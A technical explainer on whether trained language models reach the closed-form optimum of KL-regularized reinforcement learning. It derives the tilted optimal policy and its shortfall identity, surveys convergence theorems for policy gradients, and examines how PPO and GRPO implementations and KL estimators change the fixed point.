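# Do trained language models reach the exact optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning?

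## The optimal policy and the exact size of the shortfall

KL-regularized reinforcement learning adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. A reward function scores the model's responses, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty grows as the model moves away from the version that this training started from. Developers use the method to fit models to human preferences and to improve their mathematics and code. The reward for human preferences usually comes from a second model trained on human comparisons, while an automatic check can supply the reward for mathematics and code. Widely used algorithms include proximal policy optimization (PPO), group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO fits the model to pairs of preferred and rejected responses and needs no separate reward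 model.

KL-regularized reinforcement learning is one of the few training problems in machine learning whose solution can be written down. Given the starting model, the reward and the strength of the KL penalty, a short formula gives the probability that the optimal model assigns to every response. We can then ask how far any trained model is from that optimum. This matters because the derivation of DPO and the interpretation of such training as Bayesian inference both start from the formula, but neither shows that an actual training run reaches the optimum.

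### The objective

A language model reads a prompt x and writes a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, π(y | x), is the product of the successive token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so the model is a policy whose actions are whole responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set up the problem this way for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They started the policy as a copy of the pretrained model, trained it with PPO and penalized it for drifting from the original, which stayed fixed and is called the reference policy, π_ref. The reward r(x, y) is a number attached to each response. Everything below holds for each prompt separately, and so on average over prompts, so the notation mostly omits the prompt.

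The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution p differs from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y))

KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over responses drawn from p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. The "reverse" divergence KL(π ‖ q) averages over the trained policy's own responses, so it is large when the policy often produces responses that are improbable under q. The "forward" divergence KL(q ‖ π) averages over responses from q, and it is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response q can produce.

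Training with a KL penalty aims to maximize

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses from π. The KL coefficient β sets an exchange rate: one more nat of distance from the reference policy has to bring at least β of extra reward to be worth it. Ziegler and colleagues, who scaled their rewards to have variance 1 under the reference policy, used 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. (Conventions differ here. Several papers write the weight of the penalty as 1/β or 1/η, which reverses the meaning of a large value.) With β = 0 nothing holds the policy back, and the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response earns the most.

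### Deriving the optimum

For any positive β the maximizer is the tilted distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. It then divides each product by the partition function Z, which is the sum of the products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

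The proof is short and uses no calculus. Take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

Now put this expression for the reward into J. The penalty contributes −β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the reference policy cancels, and what remains is

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π at all. The second is at most zero and reaches zero only at π = π*. So π* is the unique maximizer, its value is β · log Z, and every other policy lies below it by

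J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*).

This difference is the shortfall. The identity is exact for every distribution π, however far it is from the optimum and whichever algorithm produced it. "Reaching the target" therefore means having a shortfall of zero.

The KL penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory that Todorov and Kappen developed, and Jaques and colleagues brought it to sequence models in 2017. Ziegler and colleagues gave the formula for the optimum without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved the formula for that setting and showed that maximizing the penalized reward and minimizing the reverse KL divergence to π* are the same problem. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, calls the solution classical and states the identity in the same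 form as above.

At the optimum, the log-ratio log π*(y)/π_ref(y) equals r(y)/β − log Z, which is a linear function of the reward. Two responses with equal reward therefore keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. The implicit reward of a trained policy is β times its log-ratio, and the policy would be optimal for that reward. Adding a constant to every reward for the same prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because the change in log Z cancels it.

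The optimum also cannot give probability to any response that the reference policy rules out. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the penalty is infinite for a policy that gives any probability to a response outside the reference policy's support. The optimum gives every response within that support some probability, though it may be tiny.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. The tilted weights are 0.7, 0.2·e ≈ 0.544 and 0.1·e² ≈ 0.739, so Z ≈ 1.983 and the optimum is about (0.353, 0.274, 0.373). Here is how the optimum compares with three other policies.

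| Policy | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective J | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.284 |
| Optimum | (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) | 1.020 | 0.335 | 0.684 | 0 |
| Never the second response | (0.49, 0, 0.51) | 1.020 | 0.656 | 0.364 | 0.321 |
| Always the third response | (0, 0, 1) | 2.000 | 2.303 | −0.303 | 0.987 |

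A policy that always gives the third response earns nearly twice the optimum's reward, but it has by far the largest shortfall in the table and does worse on the objective than the untrained reference policy. So once a policy has passed the optimum, its reward can keep rising during training as it moves further away. Matching the optimum's expected reward is also weak evidence that a policy is optimal. The policy that never gives the second response matches it to two decimal places but has a larger shortfall than the reference policy. Judging a trained policy requires both its reward and its KL term, and β · log Z to compare them with.

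β changes the verdict completely. At β = 0.1 the tilted weights become 0.7, about 4,405 and about 48.5 million, and the optimum itself gives the third response with probability 0.9999. The policy that always gives it now falls short by less than 0.00001. A concentrated policy is thus no proof of failed training; whether a loss of diversity counts as a miss depends on how concentrated the target is.

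The value of the optimum, β · log Z, also changes with β. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes it as a "soft" value that rises from the reference policy's mean reward, when β is very large, to the maximum reward as β goes to zero. In the example, those limits are 0.4 and 2, and the value is 0.684 at β = 1 and 1.770 at β = 0.1.

The shortfall is measured in units of reward and the distance KL(π ‖ π*) in nats, and when β is small, a small shortfall can correspond to a large distance. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, mention an earlier method, A\*-PO, that fits its policy with β = 0.001. With that β, a shortfall of 0.01, too small to see on most reward curves, corresponds to a distance of 10 nats. A policy can therefore be almost optimal by the objective and still be a very different distribution from π*. This hardly matters to someone who only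 wants high reward at a reasonable KL penalty, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to treat the trained model's outputs as samples from π*.

### One token at a time

A language model never handles whole responses at once, so the optimum has to be translated into next-token probabilities. Write s for the text so far and sa for the same text with the token a added. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use the standard recursion for this, which they credit to Ziebart and colleagues (2008). With the reward arriving only at the end, it starts from finished responses, where the soft value V(y) is just r(y), and works backwards:

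V(s) = β · log Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp(V(sa)/β)

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β)

The sum runs over possible next tokens. At the prompt, V equals β · log Z. Because the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next text, the recursion simplifies to V(s) being β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over completions of the text drawn from the reference policy.

To illustrate this with the three responses, suppose the first begins with token A and the other two begin with token B. The reference policy picks B with probability 0.3, then continues to the second response with probability ⅔ and to the third with probability ⅓. The soft value after A is 0. After B it is log(⅔·e + ⅓·e²) ≈ 1.453, a little above the average reward of 1.333, because averaging exponentials gives extra weight to the higher-reward ending. The optimal policy therefore picks B with probability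 0.3·e^1.453/1.983 ≈ 0.647, then continues to the third response with probability 0.576. The product is the third response's overall probability, 0.373, as before.

*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) states the same fact using log-ratios. At the optimum, the token log-ratios sum to r/β − log Z, and each equals the change in soft value due to its token, divided by β.

The shortfall can also be split by token. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that it equals β times the expected sum of the KL divergences, at each token, between the trained policy's next-token distribution and the optimal one, where the expectation is over responses that the trained policy writes. The result is older: *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which states a version for stochastic environments, credits Nachum and colleagues (2017) and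 Mei and colleagues (2020). For the policy that always gives the third response, the first token contributes 0.436 and the second 0.551, which again add up to 0.987. The sum includes only positions that the policy reaches, so what it would do after a prefix it never writes adds nothing to the shortfall, although never writing that prefix may already have added to it at an earlier token.

### Why the formula does not yield samples

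Computing π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) for a finished response y is easy, given the reference policy and the reward function. Sampling a response from π* is hard, because even the first token's probability depends on V, an average over every possible continuation. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote continuations of 24 tokens, so each prompt had roughly 10^113 possible continuations. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the sum over continuations as the central obstacle and train an auxiliary function to approximate it for partial responses.

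The optimum can be approximated by drawing many responses from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(r/β). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this with 8,192 responses per prompt. The quality of the approximation depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the reference policy gives to the responses that are likely under the optimum. At a large β the optimum stays close to the reference policy, and a modest pool is enough. At a small β, where checking a trained policy would be most useful, most of the weight may fall on responses that the pool does not contain. Ziegler and colleagues reported that approximating the optimum this way was not feasible for them at larger KL divergences.

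A small pool also gives an estimate of log Z that is too low on average. The estimate of Z itself is right on average, but the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. Cheng and colleagues, who use an estimate of log Z from 24 reference responses per prompt as part of a training target, show that this bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples. It can still be large when a rare response contributes most of Z. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, 24 draws miss the third response about 8% of the time, and the estimate of log Z is then at most 10, while the true value is 17.7.

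Better search algorithms do not remove the difficulty in general. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) constructs trees of responses 3m tokens long, with B choices at each step and a uniform reference policy. To come within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the target (no event's probability off by more than 1/3), any algorithm must in the worst case visit at least B^(2m)/6 different prefixes of length 2m. This rules out a sampler that is both efficient and accurate for every reward, though ordinary text has far more structure than these hardest cases.

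### Four ways to miss

Training is in effect a way to avoid this computation by storing the answer in the weights. Any shortfall that remains can come from the update rule, the optimization, the model class or the data, and often comes from more than one. A badly chosen reward is a separate problem, because a policy can have zero shortfall on a reward that was the wrong one to optimize. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) likewise distinguish choosing the wrong target from failing to approximate the chosen one.

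An algorithm may converge to a policy other than π*, because nothing guarantees that π* is the update's fixed point, meaning a policy that the update leaves unchanged. Zhou and colleagues criticize two earlier methods, CD and VAS, that steer the reference policy by its plain expected reward instead of the soft value. In the example, these methods would use 1.333 after token B where the optimum needs 1.453, so B gets probability 0.619 instead of 0.647. The shortfall here is only about 0.002, but more computation will never remove it. Zhou and colleagues also construct simple problems in which such methods provably fail to maximize the reward or to stay close to the reference policy. Zhang finds a related mismatch in updates that tilt each token's probability by its advantage, the amount by which the token raises the expected reward. The resulting token distributions multiply to the response-level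 optimum only under a special condition on their normalizing constants.

Even when the optimal policy is the fixed point of training, a run can stop before reaching it or approach it very slowly. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) found that their PPO policies were clearly below the estimated optimum after 2 million continuations, and that longer training largely closed the gap. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that convergence can be much slower. They construct a problem with a single prompt, where the reference policy gives the best response at least one time in six. Starting from the reference policy, gradient ascent with exact gradients first makes that response exponentially unlikely, even as the expected reward keeps rising. This weakens the learning signal, so getting close to the maximum reward takes exponentially many steps.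 A KL penalty to the reference policy does not prevent this. However, they measure success by reward alone, without subtracting the penalty, so the result is relevant to the regularized optimum when the penalty is weak enough for that optimum to have close to the maximum reward.

The model class may also not contain π*. If the architecture forced the second and third responses to share one probability, the best possible policy would be about (0.356, 0.322, 0.322), which falls short by 0.008 however long it trains. The choice of loss also matters in a restricted class. Zhang points out that maximizing J picks the member with the smallest reverse KL divergence to π*, whereas fitting the log-ratios by least squares can pick a different one. If π* is in the class and the data cover every response, the least-squares fit recovers it exactly. It is hard to say how large the shortfall from this source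 is for a large transformer. A perfect fit seems unlikely because the transformer's next-token probabilities would have to encode sums over all continuations in a single pass through the network, but this reasoning rests on the difficulty of the computation, not on a measurement.

Finally, the preference data may not determine the optimal policy. If human labelers compare only the first and second responses, even unlimited labels determine only the ratio of those two probabilities. At β = 1, every policy with π(2)/π(1) ≈ 0.777 fits equally well, whether it gives the third response a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) evaluate DPO-trained policies by this same shortfall, J(π*) − J(π). They exclude such cases by assuming that the model class contains the optimum, that candidate responses differ enough for comparisons to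 be informative, and that the labeled pairs cover every direction in which the policy could change. Under these assumptions, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the number of labeled comparisons.

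## Convergence theorems for policy gradients with a KL penalty

Gradient ascent converges to π* if it uses the exact gradient of the regularized objective J and can adjust the probability of every response separately. These assumptions remove sampling noise and limits of the model class, so only the optimization itself could keep a policy from reaching π*. However, the number of steps can grow exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

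### One parameter per response

Most of the theory concerns the tabular softmax policy. Each response i has its own adjustable number, a logit θ_i, and its probability is exp(θ_i) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Define the regularized reward of a response under the current policy as

Q(i) = r(i) − β · log(π(i)/π_ref(i)).

The derivative of J with respect to θ_i is then π(i) · (Q(i) − Q̄), where Q̄ is the average of Q over the policy's responses. Gradient ascent with step size α adds α times this derivative to each logit θ_i.

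With finite logits, every probability is positive, so the gradient is zero only when Q is the same for all responses. This happens only at π*, where the log-ratio equals r/β minus a constant, so gradient ascent has no suboptimal stationary point. But the factor π(i) makes the update small for any response with a small probability, however good it is, and this causes most of the problems described below.

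In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei et al. (2020) proved convergence with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability across actions. Up to a constant, this bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and adding β · log π_ref to the reward turns it into a KL penalty with any other reference. With the bonus, the gap to the regularized optimum shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Ct) after t steps, for some constant C > 0 (a "linear rate" in optimization). Without regularization, the gap to the maximum reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, and Mei et al. showed that no constant step size up to 1 improves on this rate.

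The idea of the proof is to follow the error in each logit, s_i = θ_i − log π_ref(i) − r(i)/β. At the optimum all these errors are equal, since adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. One gradient step replaces s_i by

(1 − αβπ(i)) · s_i + αβπ(i) · s̄,

where s̄ is the average error under the current policy. If αβ is at most 1, every error moves towards the average. The spread between the largest and smallest error then shrinks on each step by at least the fraction αβ · p_min, where p_min is the smallest probability that any response has during training. Huang and colleagues use this form of the argument to prove convergence to π* for a reference policy that is not uniform.

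### What the constant hides

The linear rate depends on p_min and can be very slow. If the policy starts at the reference, the argument guarantees only that p_min is at least exp(−R/β) times the smallest probability in π*, where R is the range of the rewards. In the earlier example with three responses, setting β = 1 and α = 1 guarantees that the spread shrinks by at least 3.7% per step, so it falls to a hundredth of its initial size within 122 steps. At β = 0.1, with αβ still equal to 1, the guaranteed reduction is about 3 × 10^(−17) per step.

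Much of this pessimism doesn't matter there, because the first response has a probability of only about 10^(−8) under the optimum, so an error in its logit barely affects the shortfall. But the bound also has to cover problems in which the rare response is the best one. Mei and colleagues proposed training with regularization until the best response is the most probable, then switching the regularization off. Their bound on the length of the first stage is also exponential, of order e^(1/β).

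Their simulations without regularization show how much the starting policy can affect the speed of convergence. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 for three responses, a policy that started with probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) was close to optimal after 100 steps. A policy that started at (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) first moved towards the second-best response and needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

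Later work relaxed some of the conditions. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), for example, proves the linear rate for any constant step size below an explicit bound. For problems with several decisions in sequence, Mei and colleagues assume that training starts in every possible state with positive probability. This condition matters more for language models, because their training starts at prompts and not in the middle of responses. The theorem therefore does not directly cover token-by-token training, though it fits the view in which a whole response is one action.

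The update direction also affects the speed of convergence. The natural policy gradient rescales the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* that this method comes within ε of the regularized optimum in about (1/(αβ)) · log(1/ε) steps, almost regardless of the number of states and actions.

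For whole responses and a KL penalty, the reason is easy to see. Each step updates the policy as

π_new(i) ∝ π(i)^(1−αβ) · π_ref(i)^(αβ) · exp(α · r(i)).

Taking t such steps from the reference policy gives exactly the tilted distribution with coefficient β/(1 − (1−αβ)^t). Rare responses move as fast as common ones. With αβ = 0.1, the coefficient is within about 11% of β after 22 steps, and with αβ = 1, the first step reaches π*.

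Such a step is hard to carry out because it changes every response's log-probability in line with its reward and then renormalizes, which amounts to the intractable computation that training was meant to avoid. Cen and colleagues describe PPO as a generalization of the natural policy gradient, but their theorem is about the exact update for a tabular policy. They also report that Li and colleagues (2021) found a multi-step problem on which the ordinary softmax gradient takes exponential time or longer to converge.

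### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues' theorem, mentioned in the previous section, shows that the ordinary gradient can be slow even when pretraining gives a language model a good start. They measure the quality of the start by a coverage constant, which is the expected number of draws from the policy until an optimal response appears, averaged over prompts. This constant is 6 in their problem, so 26 draws from the reference policy contain the best response with more than 99% probability.

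The problem depends on a target accuracy ε of at most 1/64. It has a single prompt and three kinds of response:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second-best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| At least 1/ε bad ones | 0 | 1/2 in total, shared equally |

The policy is a tabular softmax that starts at the reference, the gradients are exact, and the step size is at most 1/5. The mean reward starts at about 0.5, so both good responses have an advantage of about 0.5. The gradient for each response's logit is this advantage multiplied by the response's probability. The second-best response is about twice as likely as the best one, so its logit increases by about twice as much.

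Each bad response is so rare that its logit hardly falls. The bad responses lose probability mainly because the second-best response takes a growing share, and the best response loses probability in the same way. Expected reward rises on every step of this phase because moving probability away from bad responses gains far more than the 3ε lost by favoring the second-best response over the best. By the end of the phase, the probability of the best response is between ⅓·e^(−1/(4√ε)) and 7·e^(−1/(4√ε)).

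To come within ε of the maximum reward, the policy must first recover until the best response is at least as probable as the second-best. This is slow because the best response's gradient has that response's own tiny probability as a factor. The recovery takes at least e^(1/(4√ε))/(630 · α · √ε) steps. With α = 1/5, this bound is about 680 steps for ε = 0.001 and about 57 billion for ε = 0.0001. The proven bound therefore becomes large only when ε is very small.

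This result is consistent with the linear rate, because the rate's constant depends on the smallest probability reached during training. In the theorem's example, that probability becomes exponentially small even from a good start. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier lower bounds relied on other difficulties, such as a poor start, noisy gradients or interference between parameters.

They also ran a version with larger gaps, where the effect is visible at ordinary accuracies. The second-best response has reward 0.8, the best response starts with probability 1/16, and β is about 0.042. Gradient ascent with α = 1 first reached an expected reward of 0.99 at step 7,364, after a long plateau. A policy that always gave the second-best response would have a shortfall of 0.13.

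### Why the penalty acts too late

A KL penalty pushes against such a collapse, because the reference policy gives the best response often, but it does not rule the collapse out. If the probability of the best response relative to the second-best has fallen by a factor of a million since the start, the penalty adds β · log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8β to the difference between their regularized rewards. But the update to the best response's logit multiplies that difference by the response's probability, which has become tiny. The correction has less and less effect on the logit as this probability falls, because it grows only logarithmically while its multiplier shrinks in proportion to the probability.

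This weakness comes from using the reverse KL divergence. With a forward penalty, β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), the penalty's part of the gradient would be β · (π_ref(i) − π(i)), which does not vanish as a response becomes rare. Mei and colleagues note that this type of penalty, which Agarwal and colleagues had analyzed with a uniform reference, penalizes small probabilities more aggressively. However, a forward penalty has a different optimum, so it would avoid the collapse, but the policy would no longer be optimized toward π*.

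The theorem holds for every β, but only if the policy eventually gets within ε of the maximum raw reward and stays there. Under a strong penalty, π* itself misses that maximum by more than ε, so a policy that converges to π* never meets the condition and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The condition can be met only if β is at most 3ε/log 4, or about 2.2ε. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that gradient ascent is slow to reach the optimum when the penalty is strong.

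Even under a weak penalty, a policy on the plateau can have a small shortfall while remaining far from the optimum π*. At the largest β that satisfies this limit, π* gives the best response two times in three and the second-best one time in three. A policy that gives only the second-best response has a shortfall of about 2.4ε, which rises towards 3ε for smaller β. At ε = 0.0001, this shortfall is far too small to notice on a reward curve. Yet the policy is log 3 ≈ 1.1 nats from π* and practically never gives the response that π* gives most often.

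### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues propose to prevent the collapse by updating the reference policy during training. In approximate policy mirror descent, each round makes the latest policy the new reference, then trains for a while with a KL penalty for moving away from it. Each round needs to make only a modest improvement, so the penalty can be strong enough to keep the policy close to a reference that still gives good responses.

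If every round reaches its own optimum exactly, the result is simple to calculate. The first round produces π_1 ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). The second starts from π_1 and multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so π_2 ∝ π_ref · exp(2r/β). After T rounds,

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(T · r(y)/β).

This is a single tilt of the original reference policy with coefficient β/T. Resets thus change the destination as well as the speed. In the example with three responses, the first round at β = 1 lands exactly on the original optimum, and each later round moves away from it:

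| Rounds | Equivalent single coefficient | Probabilities | Expected reward | Shortfall for the original β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.400 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.353, 0.274, 0.373) | 1.020 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.092, 0.193, 0.715) | 1.623 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 0.1 | (0.00000001, 0.0001, 0.9999) | 2.000 | 0.986 |

Measured by the original objective, the policy after two rounds is almost as far below the optimum as the untrained policy. Resets can still reach the exact optimum for a particular β if each of T rounds uses coefficient Tβ. The number of rounds then has to be fixed in advance, because an extra round overshoots that optimum.

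In the experiment with larger gaps, resetting the reference every 100 steps with β ≈ 1.28 raised the reward to 0.99 by step 2,911, compared with step 7,364 for the fixed reference. The resetting run had completed 29 rounds by then, which would be equivalent to a single coefficient of about 0.044 if each round were exact, close to the 0.042 used in the fixed-reference run. The two runs therefore reached 0.99 with nearly the same effective target, but resetting took well under half as many steps. Resetting every 10 steps took 520 steps to reach the same reward.

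In practice, training rounds do not reach their targets exactly. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round ends close enough to its target, the gap to the maximum raw reward after T rounds is at most β · log(2C)/T, where C is the coverage constant of the original model. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives optimal responses at least half as often as the original model does. The closeness requirement is strict. With C = 6 and T = 100, each round must end within about 5 × 10^(−8) nats of its target, and the coverage guarantee then holds for at least 79% of prompts. They also note that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps per round. The theorem bounds only reward and coverage, so it does not show that the final policy is close to the composed tilt.

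Several well-known training recipes reset the reference model during training. DeepSeek reset it when retraining the reward model for DeepSeekMath, and periodically when training DeepSeek-R1. ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, resets it because the KL penalty towards a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow progress. For such runs, the tilted distribution defined by the original model and the stated β is the wrong optimum to compare the trained model with.

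### When the reward barely varies

Gradients can also be too small from the first step. At the reference policy every log-ratio is zero, so Q equals the plain reward and the penalty contributes nothing to the gradient. If nearly all of the policy's responses earn the same reward, the gradient is nearly zero, even if a much better response exists.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove a bound for a simple case with a reward of 1 for the single correct response and 0 for all others. They use a log-linear policy, in which each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, and no KL penalty. If p is the probability of the correct response, the length of the gradient for that prompt is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of the reward. At p = 0.001 the bound is 0.4% of its value at p = 0.5. (GRPO divides the gradient by the standard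 deviation of the reward, which raises the figure to about 6%.)

The optimum may be far away in such a case. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, π* gives the correct response 96% of the time, and the reference policy has a shortfall of 0.31. Razin and colleagues studied vanishing gradients in language model fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues group that study's result with others in which the difficulty scales with the original model's coverage. If initial coverage is good, the problem is mild at first, but a collapse in coverage can cause it later.

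A small gradient therefore has two very different explanations, since Q also stops varying when the policy reaches π*. An inequality that Huang and colleagues prove on the way to their convergence results separates the two:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ M · Var(Q)/(2β),

where the variance is over the policy's own responses and M is the largest value of π*(y)/π(y). A training run can estimate Var(Q) from its samples. If M is moderate, a small variance proves that the shortfall is small. But M is enormous when the policy has nearly lost a response that the optimum favors, and the samples will not reveal this because they almost never contain that response.

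### Shared parameters and sampled gradients

In a language model the same weights affect every response, so raising one probability changes others. Log-linear policies are the simplest model of this. For these policies, Huang and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent with a fixed reference still converges to π* if the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. After T steps the shortfall is at most

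e^(D/β) · D² · (1 + D/β)/(2βT),

where D combines the spread of the features with the size of the reward's weights. Suppose D = 1. With β = 1, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 after 272 steps. With β = 0.05, it requires about 10^13. This is only an upper bound, so the second run might finish much sooner, but it shows how little the theory promises when the penalty is weak.

*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) proves a linear convergence rate for log-linear policies in problems with continuous states and actions. The proof applies to gradient flow (the limit of infinitely small steps) and assumes that the features can represent the regularized value function up to a term that depends only on the state.

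The convergence guarantees depend mostly on assumptions like these. Huang and colleagues show that a log-linear class contains the tilted distribution if and only if its features can express the reward up to a constant for each prompt. When the features are not rich enough, the guarantees weaken. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves fast convergence only up to an approximation error, which more steps do not remove. Ge and colleagues prove only that their unregularized policies approach points where the gradient is zero, because with shared features such a point may not be optimal. Transformers are even harder to analyze because their features change during training.

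Coverage matters even more with sampled gradients than with exact ones. With a reward of 0 or 1, the basic estimate of the reward gradient is zero whenever a batch contains no correct response. In the collapse theorem at ε = 0.0001, the probability of the best response falls below 10^(−10), so two million samples at that point would include it with a probability of at most about 0.0002. The exact gradient still includes a tiny upward push on that response, but a sampled run would probably never sample it.

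Some convergence guarantees also cover learning from samples. Cen and colleagues show that with errors in its value estimates, the natural policy gradient converges as before until it reaches a floor proportional to the largest error. For log-linear policies with reference resets, Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified PPO without clipping (the limit that standard PPO places on how far an update can change the policy) needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially, roughly as C/ε³. They prove similar guarantees for methods that fit log-ratios to rewards by least squares. Both of their results are for the gap in raw reward and treat a response as a single action. In practice, responses are long sequences of tokens, where the ratio between two policies' probabilities can become very large. How this affects the guarantees is an open question.

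## What PPO and GRPO optimize as they are implemented

The guarantees in the previous section are for gradient ascent on J itself. PPO and GRPO estimate the gradient of J from sampled responses, and both modify the estimate to reduce the compute that training needs or to make training steadier. Some modifications affect only the path of training, while others change the policy it converges to. PPO, as developers usually apply it to language models, still has the tilted distribution π* as a fixed point, but GRPO in its original form has a different fixed point.

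### One update of each

PPO begins an update by sampling responses from the current policy, which it keeps as π_old. The reward function scores each finished response, and PPO subtracts β times the log-ratio of every token along the way, so a response earns r(y) − β · log(π_old(y)/π_ref(y)) in total. A second network, the critic, predicts how much of this penalized reward is still to come after each prefix. The advantage A of a token estimates how much better the outcome is than the critic predicted. PPO then takes several gradient steps to increase the average over tokens of

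min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where ρ is the token's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under π_old, and "clip" limits this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. After these steps PPO discards the responses and samples new ones.

With an accurate critic, this procedure keeps a policy at π* once it is there. The penalized reward at π* equals β · log Z for every response, so the critic predicts every outcome exactly and all advantages are zero. This holds for any clip range and any number of passes PPO makes over the batch. Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty in the reward this way, which fits their finding that longer training largely closed the gap to the estimated optimum.

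GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced with DeepSeekMath, has no critic. It samples a group of G responses to each prompt and gives every token of response i the same advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio, but it subtracts β times a KL estimate for each token directly from the objective instead of including the penalty in the reward. The form of the penalty, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and treating each token's penalty separately can each move the fixed point.

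### Where the penalty enters the gradient

Implementations estimate the KL divergence from sampled responses. With w = π_ref(y)/π(y), the usual estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are

k1 = −log w, k2 = (log w)²/2, k3 = w − 1 − log w.

The average of k1 over responses from π is, by definition, the reverse KL divergence. k3 has the same average because w averages to 1. Practitioners often prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually less noisy. The average of k2 only approximates the reverse KL divergence.

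Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and an estimator that gives the right value on average can still give the wrong gradient. The policy affects the divergence in two ways: it determines each response's log-ratio, and it determines how often each response occurs. When an estimator k is placed in the loss, it contributes its own derivative, ∇k, which captures only the first effect. Placing k in the reward treats it as a fixed score, so it contributes k · ∇log π(y) for each response y, which captures only the second. The full gradient is the sum of these two terms, averaged over responses sampled from the policy.

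For k3 in the loss, differentiation gives

∇k3 = (1 − w) · ∇log π(y).

The average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's own responses is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. In the other term, the factor w turns an average over π into an average over π_ref. What remains is −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y), which is exactly the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π). So k3 estimates the reverse divergence, but using it as a loss penalizes the forward one. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived this result and traced the practice to GRPO's pseudocode and to several open-source projects. (They call KL(π_ref ‖ π) the "reverse" divergence, the opposite of the usage here.)

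The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Estimator and place | Divergence whose gradient it supplies | Is π* still the fixed point? |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | reverse | yes |
| k1 in the loss | none (the average is zero) | no |
| k2 in the loss | reverse | yes |
| k3 in the reward | reverse minus forward | no |
| k3 in the loss | forward | no |
| k3 in both | reverse | yes |

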